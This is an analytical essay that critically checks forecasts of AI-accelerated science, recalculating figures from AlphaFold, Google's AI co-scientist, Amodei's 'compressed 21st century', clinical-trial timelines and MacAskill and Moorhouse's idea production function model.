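AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It has predicted more than 200 million structures. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods, at the current rate, would have needed 80 years and 300 billion research-hours to do what AlphaFold did in one year.

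At 2,000 hours a year, 300 billion hours is 150 million years of full-time work. MacAskill and Moorhouse count roughly ten million researchers worldwide, so all of them would have to study protein structures for 15 years to put in that many hours.

They give no derivation, and the two figures don't seem to describe the same output. 300 billion hours for 200 million structures is 1,500 hours each, or about nine months of work, which is reasonable for a protein that isn't especially difficult. But experimenters have recently been adding only about 14,000 structures a year to the public Protein Data Bank. At that rate, 200 million structures would take about 14,000 years, and 80 years would produce about 1.1 million. That is close to the size of AlphaFold's public database at the end of its first year, just before it grew to 200 million. Perhaps the 80 years refers to the smaller database and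 the 300 billion hours to the larger one.

A more basic difficulty, which MacAskill and Moorhouse partly acknowledge, is that an experimental structure is a measurement, whereas AlphaFold's is a prediction. A crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein and works out where the atoms are from the resulting pattern, or a microscopist combines many images of frozen molecules. Either can reveal something nobody expected, such as an unknown molecule lodged in the protein. AlphaFold gives the shape that the sequence probably takes, with a confidence score for each part. Some parts score poorly, often because they have no fixed shape.

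For many purposes the predicted structure is enough. A biologist who wants to know roughly where a mutation sits, or which part of a protein to cut off before an experiment, may save months. Drug design is more demanding because a drug has to fit into a small pocket whose walls can move when it binds. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that experiments allow a finer analysis of bound molecules and other properties that matter for drugs. More recent versions of AlphaFold also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, which reduces the difference between what prediction and experiment can show, but researchers still have to check the important predictions.

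AlphaFold also could not have existed without the experiments. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over five decades, and people still use new experimental structures to test and improve such systems. Dividing AlphaFold's output by the experimenters' yearly rate overlooks this dependence by treating the two as competitors.

### A decade of microbiology in two days

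The third claim is about a hypothesis. In February 2025 the BBC reported that Google's AI co-scientist had taken two days to answer a question about drug-resistant bacteria that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had worked on for about a decade. The co-scientist is a group of AI agents, built on the Gemini model, that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

The question was how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous, get into many different bacterial species. These pieces of DNA travel in particles much like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Penadés's team had found that the pieces of DNA build their own heads and then pick up tails from various phages, with each kind of tail letting them into different species. The co-scientist's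 top-ranked hypothesis was this same answer, which the team had not yet published.

But the team had given the system about a page of background, along with the question and relevant papers. New Scientist reported that the system had been given the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA make their own heads and need only tails from phages. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from phages of different species. Penadés told the magazine that the parts of the answer were already public, in different places, and that the system had put them together.

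The step was still useful, and the experts had been slow to take it because they at first assumed that the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell. A system without that assumption might well have helped them. But some of the human work behind the answer established how these pieces of DNA build their particles, and the co-scientist received those findings at the start. Comparing its two days with the whole decade counts that work only on the human side.

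The decade also included several years of experiments to show that the hypothesis was true. The co-scientist did none of these. It offered five hypotheses, all of which Penadés found sensible, and his team could see that the first was right because they had already tested it. Without those results they would have had five plausible ideas and a lot of laboratory work ahead. (They found one of the other four interesting enough to begin investigating it.)

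Two days is about 1,800 times shorter than ten years. Suppose the experiments took four of those years and nobody could have shortened them. With the right hypothesis on the first day, the project would have taken four years instead of ten, or 2.5 times faster. Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, which is a large gain for one project and much more plausible than a factor of 1,800. We also can't judge from one question with a known answer how often the system's top-ranked hypothesis is right.

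### What the work would have cost, and what it is worth

The *replacement cost* of an AI's output is the time or money people would have needed to produce it by their usual methods. Its *value* is how much better off people are for having it. GNoME's 800 years and AlphaFold's 300 billion hours are replacement costs, but they sound like measures of value.

The time people would need to do a computer's work can far exceed the progress that work represents. A person with pencil and paper might multiply two long numbers in a minute. A cheap computer chip does a billion multiplications in a second, which would take that person about 1,900 years without sleep. The world doesn't gain 1,900 years of progress from each second a phone is on, because most of those multiplications are worth doing only when they cost almost nothing.

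For most of AlphaFold's 200 million structures, the replacement cost must be far higher than the value. At $50 an hour, 300 billion hours of research would cost $15 trillion, about half of what the US economy produces in a year. Nobody was going to spend that on determining the shape of every known protein, many of which are closely related. Research funders do miss good opportunities, so their refusal to pay for something doesn't prove that it is worth less than it costs, but poor judgement can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

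A more modest calculation would count only the work that people would otherwise have done. At the current rate, experimenters would add about 140,000 structures to the Protein Data Bank in ten years. If each took 1,500 hours and AlphaFold had made them all unnecessary, which it hasn't, it would have saved 210 million hours. That is less than a thousandth of 300 billion hours. But it understates AlphaFold's value, because it leaves out the structures that nobody would have paid to determine but that somebody found useful once they were free. Each of those is worth between nothing and the cost of the experiment, and the only way to find out how much is to look at what people did with it.

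For GNoME the replacement cost is even less informative, since it measures the work needed to make more predictions with the older computer methods. Chemists already had more candidates than they could test. Adding hundreds of thousands more helps if the new ones are better, or if someone can pick out the best, but the number of candidates is weak evidence of either.

The amount of human work needed to match an AI result is a much better guide to the result's value when people were already doing that work. Penadés's team spent years on their question, so somebody clearly thought the answer was worth the effort. The same is true of famous mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades before AI solved them. With such problems, it is hard to estimate how much of the human work the AI replaced.

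Counting years can also greatly understate a discovery's importance. If one of GNoME's crystals were a room-temperature superconductor, it might be worth more than all the others combined, but at 2,800 materials a year it would count as about three hours of progress.

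## Amodei's "compressed 21st century" in biology and medicine

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He bases the forecast on the idea that one important discovery can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

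His reference rate is the pace biologists would have kept up without AI. Unlike Kurzweil's fixed year-2000 pace, it includes any acceleration that would have happened anyway, so nobody can observe it once AI is doing much of the research. He suggests estimating it from what people achieved in the 20th century or in the first two decades of the 21st.

### Powerful AI and its limits

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

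Solomonoff and other early authors turned numbers like these directly into years of progress. Amodei asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a project goes if the people or machines working on it get smarter while everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes gains little from extra pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from extra intelligence. He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

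- Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, including the rules for clinical trials.
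- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. For example, AI might develop cell tests that replace animal tests, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. He therefore rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

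Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries produce more than half of all progress in the field. Most are ways of measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks the rate of such discoveries could rise at least tenfold if there were many more talented researchers. At ten a year, biologists would make 50 in five years or 100 in ten.

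He offers several reasons. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and the same people often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Researchers could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. The successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so a lack of money can't have been the main obstacle. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

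CRISPR supports this argument less well than Amodei suggests. He writes that people had known of it since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, and took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Biologists found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but they didn't know what the repeats were for. Around 2005, once databases held enough genomes to compare, several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses. Experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. A genius in 1990 would not have had enough genomes to find the match. Powerful AI might have shortened the last few steps a lot, but for much of those 25 years progress depended on sequencing becoming cheaper.

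The factor of ten also depends on whether the rest of progress speeds up along with major discoveries. If major discoveries account for half of progress and arrive ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace, biology speeds up by a factor of 5.5 and ten years bring 55 years of progress. Amodei argues that the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries. That seems right in the long run, but the rest can take years to follow. Researchers published the key chemical change behind mRNA vaccines in 2005, and the public first received them in 2020.

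### Cancer, ageing and a lifespan of 150

Amodei lists what he thinks a century of medicine would achieve, but warns that he used no rigorous method. The list includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan.

Amodei's forecast for cancer starts from an existing trend, a fall in death rates of about 2 percent a year. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. He thinks AI could make a reduction of 95 percent or more possible. A 95 percent reduction would take 148 years at 2 percent a year, so on this measure he is forecasting well over a century of progress.

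The forecast for lifespan is much weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, and Amodei calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". But one century of data can't show whether life expectancy doubles each century or rises by about 35 years, which would bring it to only 110.

Much of the 20th-century gain also came from saving children, and that gain can't be repeated once few children die. Suppose a third of a population dies in infancy and everyone else lives to 60. Life expectancy at birth is then 40. If doctors save all the infants, it rises to 60, although adults live no longer than before. Older people gained far less. In the United States, a 65-year-old could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 more years in 2000. Another century of progress at that rate would raise the figure to about 24 years, or to age 89.

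People could live to 150 only if something slowed ageing itself, because curing diseases one at a time wouldn't add enough years. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age adds only about eight years of life. Adding 75 years this way would require cutting death rates by more than 99.8 percent at every age.

Amodei accepts that raising life expectancy to 150 would need different treatments from those that saved children. He argues that smooth trends are usually made of very different advances added together, and that human scientists would probably have found some way to continue the rise in life expectancy. He also points out that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The animals are better evidence than the trend, because they show that ageing can happen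 more slowly. Even so, a 50 percent gain on 75 years would only take people to about 112. Amodei also notes that if biologists did find a treatment that let people live to 150, they might not know it for decades. Someone who received it at 75 in 2035 would turn 150 in 2110.

### Delay and rate

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten also averages 100 a year. The two positions are consistent because he expects AI to increase the rate of discovery, meaning the number of results each year, far more than it reduces the delay between starting a project and getting its result.

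Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test in people, and AI cuts discovery to four months. Each drug then takes about 6.3 years instead of ten, which is 1.6 times as fast, a modest gain of the kind Amdahl's law predicts. But AI could also find ten times as many drugs. If the number entering trials each year rose from 100 to 1,000, the number in trials at any moment would rise from 600 to 6,000. As long as hospitals could find enough doctors and patients to test them all, ten times as many drugs would eventually finish trials each year.

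The extra drugs don't start to arrive until the first of them have been through the whole process. Until then, approvals continue at the old rate. The total over a period of T years, provided T is longer than the delay, is:

equivalent years = d + r × (T − d)

Here d is the delay before the first AI-discovered drugs arrive, and r is how many times faster they arrive after that. With a delay of 6.3 years and a tenfold rate, ten years bring 43 years' worth of new drugs. The first five years bring only five, the same as without AI. Shorter trials make a very large difference:

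| Length of trials | Years' worth of new drugs in the first 5 years | In the first 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 5 | 43 |
| 3 years | 20 | 70 |
| 1 year | 38 | 88 |

The formula also explains Amodei's two answers. If progress becomes a hundred times faster after a one-year delay, the first ten years produce about 900 years' worth of progress, but the first year produces only one year's worth.

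All of this assumes that projects can run in parallel. A chain of ten discoveries, each needing the one before it and a year of experiments, takes ten years no matter how many other chains are running. Amodei expects most major discoveries to be independent and new drugs to need only "a few tries". If a century of biology instead contains many long chains, such as the one from DNA sequencing to gene editing, 5 to 10 years may be too short, however intelligent the AI is.

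### How fast laboratories can go

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, responded to Amodei in November 2024 with *Levers for Biological Progress*, which examines delays in laboratory work. McCarty shares the hope that biology can move much faster but thinks the main bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and getting it into living cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week, partly because researchers must wait for the bacterium *E. coli* to multiply. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, while human cells divide about once a day.

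Biologists can speed some of this up. McCarty suggests that doubling the growth rate of *E. coli* would save a day or two, making a week-long procedure up to 1.4 times faster. Another bacterium, from a salt marsh in Georgia, already divides every 9.4 minutes. Cheaper materials would allow more experiments at once. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020.

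Biologists also can't predict what many experiments will show. They often don't know whether a plant gene will work in *E. coli* until they try it. When researchers deleted the Akt1 gene in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. More reasoning about existing data may not explain such results, because most methods measure only a small fraction of a cell's molecules, at a single moment.

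Robots would help less than expected if experiments keep failing for odd reasons. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining a project. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that wasn't supposed to be there.

Amodei and McCarty mostly agree about what slows biology down, but they differ about what has to come first. McCarty wants faster experiments and better measurements, partly so that people can train more capable AI on the results. Amodei expects AI to invent the faster experiments. A system as capable as the one he defines surely could, since people are already doing it. The research group E11 Bio, for example, hopes to map all the connections in a mouse's brain for less than $100 million, a job that the Wellcome Trust had priced at $10 billion. But AI would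 have to develop its new methods using the old, slow ones, so biology is unlikely to run ten times faster from the first day. If it reached that speed only gradually over a decade, it would make far less than a century of progress in that time.

### Clinical trials

McCarty leaves clinical trials out. Amodei thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large study to tell whether it is worth taking. This argument has statistical support, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many.

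His main example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators authorised after nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough and that AI-designed drugs could take about a year from start to finish. The vaccines show that design may account for little of the delay. Moderna chose the sequence for its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. But conditions were unusually favourable. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials could show a difference within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would need years to show a difference.

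Side effects are no easier to find when a drug has a strong effect. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people. If the harm appears only after two years, the trial has to run at least that long.

A drug for lung scarring shows where the time goes. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, of rentosertib. The company used generative AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives its timetable:

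| Stage | Planned end | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolling 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last of them for a year and analysing the results | December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | September 2030 | 6 |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI had taken the company from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so even if everything goes well, approval will come almost 11 years later.

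More than half of the final 48 months is spent finding patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists 47 hospitals and clinics for the trial, so each has to enrol about one patient every four months. Insilico ran its previous trial in China too because, Zhavoronkov told GEN, many people there have the disease and enrolment is very efficient. That trial treated 71 patients for 12 weeks but took 16 months, according to *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*.

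If rentosertib were twice as effective as the planners assumed, 80 patients might be enough, and at the same pace the company could enrol them in six or seven months. Approval would then take about 28 months instead of 48. This large reduction supports Amodei's point about strong drugs, but patients would still have to be treated for a year. Testing ten rival drugs for the same disease would also require ten times as many patients, which could be impossible if the disease is rare.

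AI could increase the number of approved drugs without more trials if it chose better candidates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass phase 3, so 6 or 7 percent pass all three. Doubling that share would double the number of approved drugs from trials at the same hospitals.

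So far the evidence that AI can do this is thin. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have passed phase 1 more often than others, but that the advantage might not last in later phases. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, whereas later failures are more often due to the drug not working. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS, for example, failed to get beyond an early trial. Rentosertib's results are encouraging but uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo, with overlapping confidence intervals.

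### The forecast in 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest candidate was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which pharmaphorum expected a decision in mid-March 2027. It is doubtful that zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, since Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations, and Nimbus's head of research doesn't call it one.

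Zasocitinib is a useful test of the idea that clearly effective drugs get through development quickly. After 16 weeks, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so the whole process will have taken about seven years. The large effect was evidently not enough to bring that anywhere near one year, though one drug can't settle the matter and companies may have wasted some of the time.

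Regulators and companies have begun to shorten parts of the process. In April 2025 the FDA said it would phase out required animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs. In June it announced vouchers that cut its review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Citeline reported that Insilico skipped phase 2b, a middle stage of testing, in China. These changes save months before, between and after trials, but the trials themselves take about as long as ever. A two-month review would shorten rentosertib's last 48 months to 44.

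None of this tests the tenfold estimate. The drugs now in late trials date from around 2020, when AI was far weaker than the system Amodei describes, and his period of 5 to 10 years starts only once that system exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he wrote that the system might be only one or two years away. He also widened the forecast from biology to a century of "scientific and economic progress" in a decade, and considered the possibility of a century of medical progress in "a few years".

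Amodei added in a footnote that many of the effects on society might come a few years after the technology. For medicine, the delay could take up most of the decade. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and discovered its first drugs within months, and trials then took six years, those drugs would reach patients in 2033 or 2034.

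## A century in a decade: the model of MacAskill and Moorhouse

Amodei's forecast is mainly about biology and depends on his judgement of how often major discoveries could happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse published in March 2025, covers all of science and technology and bases its forecast on a calculation. They estimate how fast the world's research effort will grow once AI does most of the work, then use an equation from growth economics to estimate the resulting progress. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

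### The last century in ten years

To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

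The danger comes from technology speeding up while people think and talk at their usual pace. If thought and conversation also ran ten times faster, history would be the same, only quicker. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse also illustrate the problem by imagining a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

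Institutions also follow their own schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an FDA committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology were advancing ten times faster, that delay would cover nearly ten months of change at the current pace. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host asked MacAskill whether Congress could meet around the clock in shifts. He doubted that this would be nearly enough, and he expected governments to take up AI advice more slowly than companies.

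The thought experiment illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. It assumes every field speeds up by the same factor, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect. They think mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, while drug development and particle physics would lag. The real decade would therefore contain a different mix of inventions from an ordinary century, even if the total were the same.

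### How fast research effort is growing

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. They estimate that this effort is growing about 25-fold a year.

That figure is the product of two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would let developers run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable AI each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this an underestimate, since developers could use some of the gains to run smarter models instead. The figure also leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, which might triple it.

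MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold fall in cost partly by comparing prices. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. But this compares only one pair of models on one test, and prices can also fall for commercial reasons.

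They also argue that the effective compute used in training grows more than tenfold a year, and that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. However, they calculate in a footnote that halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. In that case, a tenfold increase would cut the running cost only to about a third, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

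Estimates from 2026 broadly support the figure for computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of all AI chips has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That growth should slow to 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate. Some of the companies most likely to automate research are adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

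Efficiency is much harder to estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or about nine times if later improvements are included, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. If running AI became more efficient at Epoch's rate, AI research effort would again grow 25-fold a year. But Epoch's range is wide enough to allow anything from fivefold to 125-fold growth.

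MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort. They get this by dividing 2,400 percent (25-fold growth) by 4 percent. The division is correct, but it exaggerates the difference for their model, in which the long-run speed of progress depends on how often effort doubles. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years, so the more useful ratio is roughly 80.

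### Human parity and the decade after it

While AI does only a small share of research, even fast growth in its effort adds little to the total. The forecast therefore starts from *human parity*, the point at which AI systems together contribute as much research effort as all of the roughly ten million human researchers. If AI effort then grows fivefold a year, it makes up 83 percent of the total after one year and 96 percent after two.

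MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe parity as the point when AI can do almost all the cognitive work in research. This is a stronger condition than matching the total human contribution, which AI might do by proving theorems and writing software on an enormous scale while still relying on people to design difficult experiments. In that case, further growth in AI effort would add a lot of research in some fields and little in others. Their calculation needs the stronger condition because it treats AI effort as a general replacement for human effort.

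They thought AI would probably reach parity within two decades and might reach it in well under one. They estimated that GPT-4 used up to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, and that developers could make at least one more jump of that size before running into limits on power, chips or data. They expected this to be enough for AI to surpass the best human researchers, but nobody can infer that from the trend in computing power. The original version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* called parity with the best human researchers fairly likely "within the coming years", and the revised web version changed this to the coming decade or two. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that one of the strongest arguments against a large speedup is that AI able to do all of a scientist's work may still be far away.

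The paper gives two scenarios for the ten years after parity.

| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used in training | None | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort (the product) | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

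In the conservative scenario, AI reaches parity only after electricity shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop (AI improving the software that AI runs on). In the aggressive scenario, AI reaches parity early, while training runs can still grow, and the feedback loop occurs.

The conservative scenario is cautious compared with the trends of 2025, but it still requires ten years of rapid improvement, with algorithms becoming about 10,000 times more efficient and the computing power for running AI growing about a thousandfold. The growth in computing power is somewhat doubtful because running AI also takes electricity. Companies can spread this work over many sites more easily than a single training run, but they would still have to find enough power.

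### The idea production function

An *idea production function* is an equation that turns research effort into a rate of technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort and α is a constant. A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. If A doubles, the same workers and machines produce twice as much.

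The exponent of 0.75 represents *stepping on toes*, the loss from duplicated work when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling research effort speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.75, or about 1.7. A hundred times the effort speeds it up by a factor of about 32. A tenfold speedup requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort.

The exponent of −2.4 represents *fishing out*, the growing difficulty of each further advance. Once technology has doubled, the same research effort produces growth about 1/5.3 as fast, because 2^2.4 is about 5.3. Restoring the old growth rate would take about 9.2 times as much effort, rather than 5.3 times, because the extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

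With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth keeps slowing down. For technology to grow at a steady rate, S^0.75 has to rise exactly as fast as A^2.4, which means:

0.75 × growth rate of S = 2.4 × growth rate of A

If research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology grows 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, which is the paper's reference rate. A century at that rate makes an economy about 3.5 times as productive, so "a century in a decade" means achieving the same increase in ten years.

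In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill argues that the forecast already allows for future discoveries being harder, because human researchers would face the same increasingly difficult problems on their way to 2125. AI would have to solve those problems sooner, but they wouldn't be any harder.

This is right, but the reference century assumes that human research effort grows 4 percent a year, or about fiftyfold in total. If that growth came from numbers alone, ten million researchers would become 500 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that population growth, now about 1 percent a year and falling, must eventually limit the supply of researchers. If the growth of human effort dropped to 1 percent immediately, the equation would give only about 57 years of progress at the reference rate over the next century. Matching what people would really achieve by 2125 could therefore be much easier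 than matching the paper's century.

### Where the exponents come from

Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared US productivity growth with research effort since the 1930s. They measured effort by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual products, such as software and films, by the average income of men with a university degree. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. An advantage of this method is that less talented researchers, who tend to earn less, count for less.

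On this measure, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to 4. Productivity growth ended up somewhat lower, so growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

The fishing-out exponent is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while technology grew by about 1.5 percent, so the exponent is a little over 3. The 2017 paper gives 3.4. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a later figure of 3.1, or 2.4 if stepping on toes explains part of the decline.

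The evidence for 0.75 is much weaker. Bloom and colleagues assumed no stepping on toes in their main results, and tried 0.75 in an appendix to check that research productivity would still be falling. They didn't estimate the value, and wrote that there was no consensus on it. They also expected sudden expansions of research to cause more duplication than gradual ones, and a ten-million-fold increase in a decade would be very sudden.

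But MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent effect to a decline in researchers' average ability. The most able people become researchers first, so an expanding profession has to recruit less able ones. Copies of an AI don't differ in ability, so the exponent might be closer to 1 for them.

The exponents are also averages across very different fields. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues put the fishing-out exponent at only 0.2. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, but chips improved so much over that period that each doubling made the next only slightly harder. For corn yields, the exponent was between 4.5 and 7.2. If AI did most of its research in fields like chips, those fields could progress far faster than an economy-wide exponent implies. The effect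 on the whole economy would depend on how much other fields held back growth.

An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. If so, the exponent could still describe how productivity has responded to research in the past, but some of the difficulty of raising productivity would lie in getting companies and customers to use inventions, and more research might do little to change that.

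The greatest uncertainty is whether the equation applies to changes so far outside the historical record. The data cover a 23-fold rise in effort over roughly eight decades in one country, while the conservative scenario involves a ten-million-fold rise in one decade. The equation might still hold, but even careful measurement of the past cannot show that it does.

### From 620-fold to 1,000-fold

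MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort has to grow to produce a century of progress in ten years. They begin with a simple case in which progress immediately becomes ten times faster and stays at that pace.

Effort must first jump 21.5-fold to overcome stepping on toes. After that, technology improves ten times as fast as usual, so fishing out also happens ten times as fast. Effort has to keep pace by growing at 40 percent a year instead of 4:

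21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

The paper therefore states that effort must rise by a factor of 600 or more. A 600-fold rise over a decade is an average growth of about 90 percent a year.

However, an instant 21.5-fold jump isn't realistic. If effort instead grows by the same percentage every year, the later years have to make up for the slower early ones, so effort has to end up at more than 21.5 times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated numerically that it would need to grow by around 100 percent a year. Doubling every year multiplies effort by 1,024 in ten years. The paper gives the increase as 600-fold in one place and roughly 1,000-fold in another.

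Both figures turn out to be too low. To run a century at ten times the speed, effort has to grow in one year as much as it would normally grow in ten. Ten years at 4 percent is an increase of 48 percent, not 40. With that change, the path with the sudden jump requires about 1,090-fold growth. For other paths the equation has an exact solution:

equivalent years = ln(1 + 0.03 × ∫₀ᵀ S(t)^0.75 dt) / 0.03

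S(t) is research effort relative to its starting level, T is the period in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling effort every year for ten years gives about 81 equivalent years. For a full century, effort must grow about 2.2-fold a year, or roughly 2,700-fold over the decade. That total is several times the paper's threshold but far less than the ten million-fold growth in the conservative scenario.

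### More than 300 years

For the conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that technology reaches about 50 times its starting level within a decade, or more than 300 years of progress at the reference rate. The exact solution gives about 33 times the starting level, or 279 years of progress. They may have calculated in whole-year steps, which would explain most of the difference. The table uses the exact solution and assumes that effort grows fivefold a year from its level before AI.

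| Years after human parity | Speedup factor | Equivalent years so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 37 | 81 |
| 10 | 40 | 279 |

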